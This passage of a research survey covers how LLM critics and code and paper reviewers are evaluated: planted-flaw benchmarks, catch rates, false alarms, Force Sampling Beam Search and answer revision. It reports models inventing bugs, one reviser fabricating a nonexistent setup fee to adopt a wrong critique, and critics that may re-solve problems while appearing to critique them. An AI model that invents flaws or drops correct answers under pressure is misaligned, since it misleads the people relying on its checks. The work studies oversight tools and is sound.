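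How security flaws are found also affects which ones end up in a dataset. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) used vulnerabilities at Airbnb that outside researchers reported for rewards, hired testers found, or the company's own engineers reported. A confirmed vulnerability had to be in the code just before its fix and gone just after, so the fix shows where the flaw was. Failures to check a user's permissions were heavily over-represented, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute to these sources. Their test on individual code changes also left out vulnerabilities that arose from several changes together. Such flaws may be particularly hard to find, since no single change looks dangerous.

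### FindTheFlaws

McAleese and colleagues studied mostly short programs and did not release their data. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five public datasets for research on scalable oversight. They contain long solutions or arguments, and people have annotated the flawed ones to explain what is wrong. Some flaws were planted and others arose naturally.

The table shows how often the best model named the error that an expert had recorded. Claude Sonnet judged whether the model's description of the error was equivalent to the expert's. The last column gives the same measure for a person or, in the two datasets where the flaws are in science or mathematics solutions, for a language model that could also see the correct solution.

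| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Best catch rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | GPT-4 planted them; the researchers revised them | 74.7% | 92.6% (model with the correct solution) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | GPT-4 drafted them; experts modified most | 65.4% | 73.8% (model with the correct solution) |
| Adversarial MedQA (medical exams) | GPT-4's own mistakes, which clinicians described | 66.2% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
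| Meta Python650 (arguments about programs) | Faults in GPT-4's arguments, which programmers described | 60.6% | 59.6% (one programmer) |
| Alt Meta Python650 (arguments with the right verdict) | As above | 23.6% | 26.4% (one programmer) |

The fifth dataset, CELS, contains arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. At least two experts checked each sentence, and the tests use only sentences on which they agreed. All the models did much worse on Lojban than a human expert did. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

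Even experts had trouble establishing what was wrong. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues left these questions out of their tests. The flaws that experts record may also depend on what they expect to find. Partway through the work, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did poorly on the medical questions. The clinician who worked on every question agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of questions before hearing this and 57.6% afterward.

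### Deciding whether a critique names the flaw

A critique is easy to match to a known flaw when it describes the flaw exactly, but many critiques do not. In the file-access function, the flaw is that the path check mishandles directories with similar names. A critique that says only "This path check is unsafe" identifies the right line but doesn't explain the problem. Another might object to the same line only because of "..", which is a false reason. A rule that requires only the right location would count both as catches, even though neither describes the flaw.

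Nguyen and colleagues therefore use two stages. The reviewer must quote a passage that roughly contains the altered text, and a judge model must then rate its explanation at least 3 out of 5 for identifying the same error. This excludes comments that quote the right passage for the wrong reason, but it could also reject good comments. If an error makes the abstract contradict a table, a reviewer who quotes the unaltered table may describe the contradiction correctly and still fail the first stage.

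Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri instead have a judge model decide whether the reviewer's findings would have mitigated the vulnerability. The two rules can give different results. For example, CriticGPT said symbolic links could bypass the file-access test, but the only specific function it recommended does not handle them. A judge looking for the flaw would count this as a catch, but one looking for an effective fix might not.

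Models score much lower when they must identify the error in a flawed solution as well as recognise that the solution is flawed. On GPQA Diamond Plus, OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 95.8% of the flawed solutions as flawed, but matched the expert's description of the error on only 61.8% of them. For GPT-4o, the figures were 74.9% and 41.0%.

Some of these failures may be due to the answer key. On this dataset, a critic has to name the first error in a solution, and people can reasonably disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. For example, an expert might record an unjustified assumption in the second step, while a critic objects to the false equation that follows from it in the fourth. The model that could compare the correct and flawed solutions agreed with the recorded error only 73.8% of the time, so a catch rate of 65.4% looks much closer to the practical maximum.

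An argument about a program can also reach the right conclusion through flawed reasoning. Recchia and colleagues had programmers examine 648 arguments by GPT-4 that were right about whether a program worked, and the programmers found problems in 323 of them. The low scores on Alt Meta Python650 suggest that neither models nor people are good at naming such problems, or at least at agreeing on what they are.

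Several benchmarks use panels of judge models to make matching more reliable. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used three judges from different companies, which agreed unanimously in 93.5% of cases. One of the three judged about a third of the cases again with the full paper in view, mostly because the judges had been unsure, and this reversed 2.7% of all decisions. The judges' consistency is encouraging, but the researchers compared their procedure with a human annotator on only one paper. Yang and colleagues labelled 40 reviews themselves and found very high agreement with their panel (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). Litvak only spot-checked a few of the judge's decisions, after early versions of the matching had proved too simplistic.

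No matching rule can give credit for a real flaw that is missing from the list. Research papers already contain errors before any are planted, and Nguyen and colleagues note that without experts they can't tell comments about these existing errors from false alarms. Benchmarks that use human review comments as the answer key have the same problem, because a model may make a valid point that the human reviewers missed. Yang and colleagues discuss adding valid model-written comments to the key, but point out that it would still omit the bugs that models fail to find.

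### Recent catch rates

In an early experiment described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven. Recent tests are much larger:

| Benchmark | Flaws | Who planted or found them | How the study scored matches | Best catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* (2025) | 713 errors that undermine claims in papers | Language models | Automatically, on the model's ten likeliest error passages | 39.1% |
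| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in papers from eight fields | Gemini 3 Flash | Quoted passage, then a judge model | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three judge models | 70.6% and 81.1% |
| Litvak | 100 errors in psychology papers | Litvak, with Claude | A judge model | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 known bugs in public code | Software developers | Three judge models, on the first five comments | 71.9% |
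| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri | Known vulnerabilities: 40 in code changes, 49 in whole repositories | Outside researchers, testers and engineers | A judge model | 57% and 69% |

The rates in the table depend on how hard the researchers made the flaws, which differs from study to study, so they don't show that current critics catch about 70% of errors in general. Zubeldia and colleagues planted mathematical errors ranging from a flipped sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense. Most systems caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, so a different mix would have given a different total. Some samples are also small. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's rate of 57% has a 95% interval of 42% to 72%. They measured it after a round of improvements to the reviewer's instructions based on its failures, and they warn that such improvements may not carry over to new vulnerabilities.

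Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative than comparisons across benchmarks. On CRBugBench, the catch rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 about five months later. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the catch rates of three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points. Two smaller models that other researchers had trained to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors, even in that field.

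Different models also miss different errors. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model, and all of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. Other current models can therefore catch many of the errors that a single model misses.

A critic can also raise its catch rate by making more comments. In Litvak's test, Reviewer3, a commercial tool, made 125 comments and caught 30 errors, while GPT-5.5 made 512 comments at its higher reasoning setting and caught 71. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that tools such as Reviewer3 score low partly because they offer only a few high-priority comments. Yang and colleagues limit this advantage by counting only the first five comments, which the reviewer must rank by severity. Litvak set no such limit and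 did not check how many of the other comments were correct.

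## False alarms and their trade-off with coverage

A critic that makes more claims has more chances to identify a planted flaw. Suppose each comment independently has a 5% chance of identifying it. A critique with n comments then catches the flaw with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five comments and 92% for fifty. The critic that writes fifty comments is no more perceptive, and its reader has to work through dozens of useless ones. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug.

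Real comments aren't independent, because a critic that overlooks something once will often overlook it again. Extra comments therefore don't always help, as Litvak's results for GPT-5.5 showed, but a catch rate alone doesn't penalize them. *FLAWS* limits the number and length of the passages that a model may mark, since a model that marked the whole paper would always include the error. Even with this limit, a critic isn't penalized for marking as many passages as it's allowed.

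### Counting false claims

The most informative way to count false alarms is to have people check every mistake the model reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. It reported 316 mistakes in 60 randomly chosen papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. The checker averaged about five reported mistakes per paper, including just under one false alarm. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

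The human researchers classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as more substantive. A reader who dismisses the rest as nitpicks would conclude that only 27% of the checker's claims were worth making. That standard is probably too harsh, since a minor mistake can still be worth correcting, but it shows how much the false-alarm rate depends on whether nitpicks count as false alarms.

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and raters sometimes don't do it. In Kim and colleagues' study, one expert admitted not going through a paper's code to verify an AI reviewer's claims about it. Another checked several claims by asking Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

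It takes less work to count every claim that doesn't match a listed flaw as false. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) does this with 150 planted errors in 30 documents and programs. The list omits defects that were already there, so the count is only an upper limit on the number of invented flaws, and it may be far too high if the original answers were poor.

Precision also gives a critic no credit for correctly finding no problems in a sound paper. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which estimates precision with judge models, skips any paper in which the checker found no problem, because precision divides by the number of claims, which is zero in that case.

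### Answers believed to be sound

Researchers can test a critic for false alarms by running it on answers they believe are flawless. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 small tasks, so a critic that rejects everything is right on only half the programs. The five models they tested often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix.

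Jin and Chen's instructions asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. The order may matter, because a model that has already answered "no" then has to name a fault. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review the code describing computer chips, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved results more than anything else the researchers tried.

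For real software, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, assembled 500 "clean" code changes alongside 500 that needed substantive work. They screened the clean ones in several steps:

1. A language model read the human reviewers' discussion three times and found no request for a change in any of the three runs.
2. An algorithm that traces later bug fixes back to their origin found no missed bug.
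3. The researchers matched the clean changes to the others on properties such as size, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by length.
4. Two annotators checked each one by hand.

Any comment on a change labelled clean counts as a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing algorithm can miss bugs, so a critic that finds a real flaw nobody has noticed is penalized for it.

This may happen often with strong critics. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* examined the reasons behind 27 rejections, by Claude 5.5 models, of software patches that counted as correct:

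| What the rejection claimed | Number |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the official fix also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the task asked for | 5 |
| A real defect within the task | 1 |
| A defect that does not occur | 1 |
| Something the researchers could not verify | 2 |

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) classifies 24 of the 27 supposed false alarms as descriptions of real defects. The people who classified them agreed poorly on whether a defect went beyond the task (a kappa of 0.20), so the second row is the least certain. Whether these rejections were mistakes depends on the purpose of the review. They give a wrong answer to a developer who wants to know if the patch does its job, but they are useful to one who wants to know what is wrong with the code.

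Passing a set of tests shows only that a program works on the inputs tested, and a person's approval can be even weaker evidence that an answer is correct. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the contractors. Still, it suggests that a sizeable minority of the answers rated "flawless" had flaws.

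### Real and invented bugs rise together

McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch planted and known ones. Models' critiques contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs than those of human contractors. CriticGPT's rates of both were substantially lower than ChatGPT's, but the researchers still call them "quite high". When people wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help, the rates were between those of CriticGPT alone and people alone.

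Part of the gap between models and people may come from the length of their critiques. Contractors recorded whether a critique contained at least one invented problem, and people working alone made fewer comments. If one claim in ten is false, a critique with four claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one false claim, compared with 10% for a critique with a single claim.

Training also moved the critic along this trade-off. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT's claims were more often right, but it caught fewer of the known bugs. The researchers wanted to recover some of that lost coverage without adding many false claims.

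### Force Sampling Beam Search

Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, needs no further training. It relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which every comment follows a passage quoted from the answer, and on the reward model trained on contractors' ratings. It works like this:

1. **Force a quotation.** The program writes the marker that opens a quoted passage, so the critic has to pick some part of the answer and comment on it. The critic produces four different continuations.
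2. **Keep the best two.** The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the two with the highest scores.
3. **Force another comment.** The program removes the ending from each of the two, along with a last paragraph that quotes nothing, and opens a new quotation. The critic continues each in four ways, which makes eight new critiques.
4. **Repeat.** The program again keeps two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds.
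5. **Choose.** The first round yields 4 critiques and the other three yield 8 each, so there are 28 in total. The program picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A cautious critic would stop after one or two points unless forced to make more. The reward model then has to filter out the bad forced comments.

The length modifier is the amount added to a critique's reward score for each passage it quotes, so a higher modifier favors longer critiques. Suppose three of the 28 critiques have two, four and six quoted passages and reward scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.1. With a modifier of 0, the shortest has the highest total. With 0.2, the totals are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3, and the middle one is highest. With 0.4, they are 1.8, 2.3 and 2.5, and the longest is highest. McAleese and colleagues used four settings, which gave critiques with about two,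 three, four and five quoted passages on average. Their standard version of CriticGPT uses the third setting.

Each setting produces a critic with its own rates of comprehensive critiques and spurious claims. Plotting these rates against each other traces a frontier along which both rise together. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never reached CriticGPT's precision, so CriticGPT's training improved the trade-off itself.

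McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the frontier is best for helping contractors produce training data. Finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each point, which they considered too expensive. The search also relies on the reward model, including where that model is unreliable, so it may keep obscure invented bugs that contractors couldn't tell from real ones.

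Trębacz and colleagues later adjusted a similar trade-off by varying a reviewer's written instructions, from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Products already have such a choice built into their defaults. The standard instructions of one commercial reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested encourage it to report only important findings, so its catch rate partly reflects what it was told to leave out.

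A better reviewer can increase coverage and reduce false alarms at the same time. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole project and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. More computation at review time mostly reduced false alarms.

### What a catch is worth

Choosing a point on the frontier means deciding how many false claims a catch is worth. Suppose critic A catches a serious flaw 80% of the time and makes 3 false claims per critique, while critic B catches it 50% of the time and makes 0.5. If a catch is worth V and a false claim costs c, the net values per critique are:

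- Critic A: 0.8V − 3c
- Critic B: 0.5V − 0.5c

A is better when 0.3V > 2.5c, which means when V/c exceeds about 8.3. The table gives the net values in units of c:

| V/c | Critic A | Critic B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.6 | −0.25 | Neither |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | B |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | A |
| 50 | 37.0 | 24.5 | A |

Below a ratio of 1, even B costs more than it brings in.

This assumes that every answer contains a serious flaw. If only one in ten does, and the critics make false claims about sound answers as often as about flawed ones, they catch a tenth as many flaws and the threshold rises to about 83. So noisy critics will look more useful on a test set where every program has a bug than they would be in ordinary work.

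In a security review, V can be very large. Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to dismiss a false claim about the file-access function. If one program in ten is insecure, critic A is the better choice when catching the hole saves more than about 21 hours of work. Preventing a leak of private keys could easily save that much. In a style check, a catch might save a later reader a minute of confusion, and dismissing a false complaint might take just as long. The ratio is then around 1, and a team would do best with a critic that flags very few problems, or with no critic.

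High stakes can also raise c, because someone has to take each claim seriously. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a scan of the program's code with Anthropic's Mythos model. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team found that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, so a critic's precision can differ considerably between kinds of claim.

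### False-alarm rates in use

Published false-alarm rates vary widely, mostly because studies count different things. In Zeng and colleagues' main comparison on SWR-Bench, which used models from 2025, the best combination of tool and model made 1.3 comments per code change, of which 1.1 matched no listed flaw. The worst made about eight, nearly all unmatched. The best combination's precision was only 17%, but half of the changes had no flaws to match. If it commented equally often on clean and flawed changes, its precision on the flawed ones was about 33%.

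Vendors report much lower false-alarm rates. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The reviewer made an average of 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of under 50 lines. But engineers may ignore a incorrect finding without marking it, so the share marked incorrect is best read as a lower limit on the false-alarm rate.

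On a stricter measure, Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer. The remaining comments must include nitpicks and correct findings that nobody fixed, as well as false alarms. A precise reviewer may also miss many defects. The strongest reviewer tested on *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of real defects, found only about a third of them.

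Curl's security reports show how quickly such rates can change. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 5% of the reports received that year, as of July, described genuine vulnerabilities, and about 20% were "AI slop". By April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the genuine share was back to 15% or 16%, although reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them now involved AI. Each genuine vulnerability came with about 19 other reports in 2025, and with five or six in 2026. Better models may not explain the whole recovery, because people chose what to submit and curl had stopped paying rewards for reports.

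### The cost to readers

False reports helped end curl's bug-bounty rewards. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes Stenberg as writing that these reports took "a serious mental toll" and that it sometimes took a long time to debunk them.

The broadest evidence comes from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, who surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The table gives the share of respondents who met each problem with AI reviews at least half the time:

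| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| The AI's comments missed important issues | 54% |
| The comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| The comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| The comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| The comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Missed issues top the list, so a reviewer that avoided false alarms by reporting fewer issues would not satisfy these developers. Still, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved the speed. These are impressions, however, and developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code.

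When AI comments appeared on code they were reviewing, 89% of respondents had checked whether the comments were valid. As an example of the risk of not checking, one developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described people changing working code and introducing problems because of comments that looked plausible but made no sense.

False alarms also affect how people treat later comments. Another interviewee said that the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. The calculation for critics A and B leaves this effect out because it counts the harm of each false claim separately. Suppose that readers, tired of A's false claims, skip half of its critiques. A then effectively catches 40% of the flaws and still makes 1.5 false claims per critique, so B is better however much a catch is worth.

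## Whether revised answers improve

A false alarm wastes a human reader's time. It can do more harm when a model acts on it, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Researchers can measure a critique's harm or benefit without rating the critique itself, by giving it and the original answer to a reviser (the model or person that writes a new answer) and scoring the result. This method works best where scoring is easy, as with mathematics problems that have an answer key or programs that must pass a set of tests.

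In an example from *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model had to work out how many lawns three people could mow together in two hours. Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn takes 24. The model calculated that they would mow 2.5, 2.5 and 5 lawns separately, rounded the halves down and answered 9. In its critique, it objected that the three work together, so part-mown lawns count. It then revised its answer to 10, which is correct.

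### Fixes and breaks

A revision can fix a wrong answer or break a right one. Let the fix rate f be the share of wrong answers that become right, and the break rate b the share of right answers that become wrong. If a share p of the answers were right to begin with, the gain in accuracy is:

gain = (1 − p)f − pb

Suppose f is 0.4 and b is 0.1:

| Right at the start (p) | Fixed | Broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
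| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |

The gain is zero when p = f/(f + b), which is 0.8 here. The fix and break rates are the same in every row, so the gain depends only on p, and the same critic can improve one set of answers and worsen another.

Final accuracy alone doesn't show how a critique affected an answer. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond better to criticism, points out that a final answer can be right because the critique fixed it or because it was already right. A final answer can also be wrong because the problem was too hard for the model or because the model gave up a correct answer under criticism.

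In practice, f and b also depend on the answers. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL to help a model revise programs, and tested it on three sets of programming problems. The fixes and breaks they list add up to the change in accuracy, so they must be shares of all programs. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and right programs gives f and b:

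| Problems | Right before | Right after | f | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (hard competition problems) | 7.9% | 11.8% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent problems) | 30.5% | 33.2% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| MBPP+ (basic tasks) | 77.8% | 78.8% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

If the rates from CodeContests had held on MBPP+, the critic would have lowered accuracy there by about 7 percentage points. Instead, accuracy rose by one point, because revisions rarely broke the easy programs. The formula is therefore good for describing a result, but it can't predict how a critic will affect answers of a different kind.

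### The effect of a second attempt

To find out whether critiques do more than prompt a second attempt, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways of improving their summaries:

- **Critique-based revision.** The model wrote several critiques, chose the one it scored as most likely to be helpful, and revised the answer with that critique in view.
- **Direct revision.** The model revised the answer without a critique.
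- **Resampling.** The model wrote eight new answers from scratch and chose the one it scored as least likely to contain a flaw.

The model had to write a revision even when the original summary was good, so the researchers let it keep whichever of the two summaries it scored as less likely to be flawed. This should lower the break rate. Without this option, small models did exceptionally badly at revising with critiques.

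For large models, revisions based on a critique appeared to be better than revisions made without one, but only when the model had chosen the critique from several. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, although the results were noisy. This is evidence that the content of a critique matters, because the model revised better with a good critique than with a weaker one.

The experiment is weaker evidence that critiques are worth the computation they require. Resampling did about as well as writing eight critiques and choosing among them, with roughly the same computation. Writing eight direct revisions and choosing the best seemed to work better than using critiques. That comparison slightly favours direct revision, because the model chose among finished summaries rather than critiques that still had to lead to good summaries. But this advantage wouldn't matter to someone who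 only wants better summaries.

Xi and colleagues report a more favourable result for critiques of mathematics solutions. They had a model answer each problem several times and took the most common answer as final. Rounds of answering, critiquing and revising used computation more effectively than generating three times as many independent answers. Their critic was trained specifically for this task, whereas Saunders and colleagues used one model for every task, so the difference may be due to the critic as well as the subject.

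### Critiquing or solving afresh

Tang, Li and colleagues built their benchmark around revision, partly because they had found that critiques with correct verdicts were often poor. The benchmark contains 2,093 solutions to problems from eight existing tests, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. About half of the solutions are correct. To make critiquing harder, the researchers preferred correct solutions from weak models, which often reach the answer through muddled steps, and wrong solutions from strong models, whose detailed reasoning gives a critic more to examine.

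The critic must examine a solution step by step, stop at the first error, give a verdict and write a corrected solution, all in one output. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The table compares this score with the share of problems that the same model got right when it solved them without seeing anyone else's solution:

| Model | Solving alone | Critiquing and correcting | Difference |
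|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% | −3.5 |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% | +6.3 |

Tang, Li and colleagues measure improvement from a baseline of 50%, the score for accepting every solution unchanged, and all six models beat it. But four of the six would have scored higher on average by ignoring the given solutions and solving the problems themselves, though the difference for LLaMA is negligible. For those four models, scores above 50% are therefore not evidence that critiquing helped.

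This comparison is fair only if both columns cover the same questions. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but the scores are consistent with it. For example, LLaMA's score of 32.6% for solving GPQA problems on its own matches 62 correct answers out of 190, and the benchmark has 190 GPQA solutions to critique. The full GPQA Diamond set has 198 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 32.6%.

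The results behind the averages also differ widely between tests. On the hardest mathematics, models usually did better with a solution to critique than alone, but half of those solutions were already right, and most models solved fewer than half of the problems alone. On olympiad problems, GPT-4o scored 36.3% alone and 45.3% after critiquing, but it would have scored about 50% by leaving every solution unchanged. A convincing result has to beat both the model's score alone and the score from changing nothing. Only ten of the 48 combinations of model and test do, and five of those belong to o1-mini. The other five exceed 50% by less than 4 points.

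Even o1-mini's lead over solving alone is doubtful. Alone, it got 20.1% on the College Math test and 68.1% on the ARC science questions, while every other model got at least 40% and 86%. An OpenAI model built for reasoning is unlikely to be that much worse at these problems, so the scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. The critique instructions, which prescribe a detailed layout, could have fixed the format without improving the reasoning. Without these two tests, o1-mini's average lead shrinks from 6.3 points to about 0.2.

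The same problem affects the finding that only o1-mini benefited from critiquing its own solutions. It gained 3.3 points on average, while the other models lost between 1.8 and 5.1. Its largest gains were again on College Math and ARC.

Tang, Li and colleagues anticipated that models might skip the critique and just solve the problem. They wrote a check in which another model looks for two shortcuts:

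- solving the problem first and writing the critique afterwards;
- pointing out an error but then giving a separate solution instead of repairing the original.

Expert annotators reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the intended format, so the researchers did not require the check. But the check covers only what the critic writes down. The instructions ask the critic to recalculate each step, and a critic that does this re-solves much of the problem. A reasoning model like o1-mini can also work out its own solution before writing its visible answer.

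Solving the problem again is a good way to check a solution, and human teachers do it too. But it makes the quality of a critique hard to measure when one model writes both the critique and the correction. Nobody else has to understand the critique, so the correction can be right even if the critique is wrong or incomprehensible.

Re-solving alone can't explain the low scores, since models that ignored the given solutions would have scored higher. Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored 94.3% on ARC when answering on its own but 72.6% when given solutions to critique, so it probably accepted many wrong solutions or replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Some critics may also have been checking their own mistakes, because the solutions came partly from large Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models.

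### The reviser's skill

With a separate reviser, the critique has to communicate something, but the result also depends on the reviser. Xie and colleagues paired critics and revisers of three sizes, before training any of them, and gave the critics the results of running the programs. With the largest critic, the number of solved problems fell by 11% for the smallest reviser but rose by 9% for the middle one and 50% for the largest. These percentages look like changes of one to five problems, so they are only suggestive. Still, a small reviser may be unable to carry out advice that helps a large one.

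*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found a similar gap between detecting an error and correcting it. Chang and Geng had a model check other models' answers to questions about cause and effect, then asked those models to revise their answers. About half of the errors the checker detected remained after revision. A low fix rate can therefore mean that the critic missed the error, that it explained the error badly, or that the reviser couldn't correct it.

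### Critiques that contain the answer

Consider three critiques of the wrong answer to the lawn problem:

- "You rounded the part-mown lawns down, but the three people work together."
- "The answer should be 10."
- "Something is wrong. Try again."

All three critiques could lead to a revised answer of 10, but only the first explains the flaw. The second gives the answer, which the reviser can copy without understanding it, and the third gives only a verdict.

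If the goal is a correct answer, a critique can simply supply it. That is less useful to an evaluator who needs a reason to believe that 9 is wrong, and a test based on revision can't distinguish a critique that supplies the answer from one that explains the error. In programming, advice and answers are also hard to separate. For the file-access function, "Use `commonpath`" is useful advice and also most of the correction.

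Xie and colleagues found that programs changed more when the reviser used CTRL's critiques than when the base model critiqued its own work. The average similarity between the old and new programs was 0.31 with CTRL's critiques and 0.48 with the base model's. Some of the larger changes may reflect deeper criticism, since a program built on the wrong method needs a different method. But the sample critiques used in CTRL's early training recommended starting again when a program failed every test, so for such programs the benefit may come partly from a fresh attempt.

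### Revisers that obey bad critiques

A model revising its answer may follow a critique even when the critique is wrong. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, a model correctly calculated that the fees on a house sale would exceed the budget by $9,500. It then received a politely worded critique that included praise for the calculation, a suggested answer of $11,403, and a question about whether it had missed a setup fee. The problem contained no setup fee, but the model invented one and changed its answer to $11,403.

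The tone of a critique affects how readily models change their answers. On questions about cause and effect, an authoritative tone raised GPT-3.5's break rate by 14.8 percentage points compared with a polite one, but the model fixed no more errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the break rate rose by 8.2 points and the fix rate by 9.2. On mathematics problems in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, all the models did better with the authoritative tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 98.0% right after authoritative critiques and 94.4% after polite ones, compared with 95.4% before any critique.

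Two critics that make the same claims can get different scores if one words them more confidently. A reviser that rarely changes its answers can also make a bad critic look harmless, because it ignores false claims and so keeps the break rate (the share of correct answers that become wrong after revision) low. A reviser that follows most critiques reveals more about the critic, but it would be a poor choice in ordinary use.

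### The grader of the revision

Where there is no simple answer key, someone has to judge whether the revised answer is better. Chang and Geng had two judge models, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, grade identical responses from five models. They then compared the number of answers that critiques had fixed with the number they had broken:

| Model that revised its answers | More fixed or broken, according to GPT-4o | According to GPT-5.2 |
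|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed | Fixed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fixed | Broken |
| GPT-3.5 | Fixed | Broken |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed | Broken |
| GPT-4o | Broken | Broken |

The answers and critiques were the same for both judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Critiques seemed to help four of the five models according to one judge, but only one according to the other. The results differed most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had 30 more fixes than breaks with GPT-4o as the judge, but 11 more breaks than fixes with GPT-5.2. Its break rate was 17.1% with GPT-4o and 33.3% with GPT-5.2.

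The stronger judge is more likely to be right, but it can still be wrong. The results on tone rely on GPT-4o's grades, so they could be wrong for the same reason. Grading revisions with a judge model brings back much of the difficulty that the revision test was meant to avoid. An answer key or a good set of tests removes most of that difficulty, which is why the clearest results come from mathematics and programming.

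### Critics trained on successful revisions

Researchers can also reward a critic directly for successful revisions. Xie and colleagues first trained CTRL on sample critiques. A model had written these with the results of running each program in view, but the critic had to learn to write them without seeing the results. The reinforcement learning that followed had four steps:

1. The critic writes several critiques of the same program.
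2. A fixed reviser writes a new program from each critique.
3. A revision scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes critiques more likely if their revisions scored above the group's average, and less likely if they scored below it.

The comparison is fairly well controlled because the problem, the original program and the reviser are the same for the whole group. Chance still affects the result because each critique leads to only one revision. If every revision passes or every revision fails, the critic learns nothing from the group.

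The table shows the results on CodeContests. The last column is an F1 score for the critic's verdicts, averaged over programs that passed and failed, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Critic | Right after revision | f | b | Verdict score |
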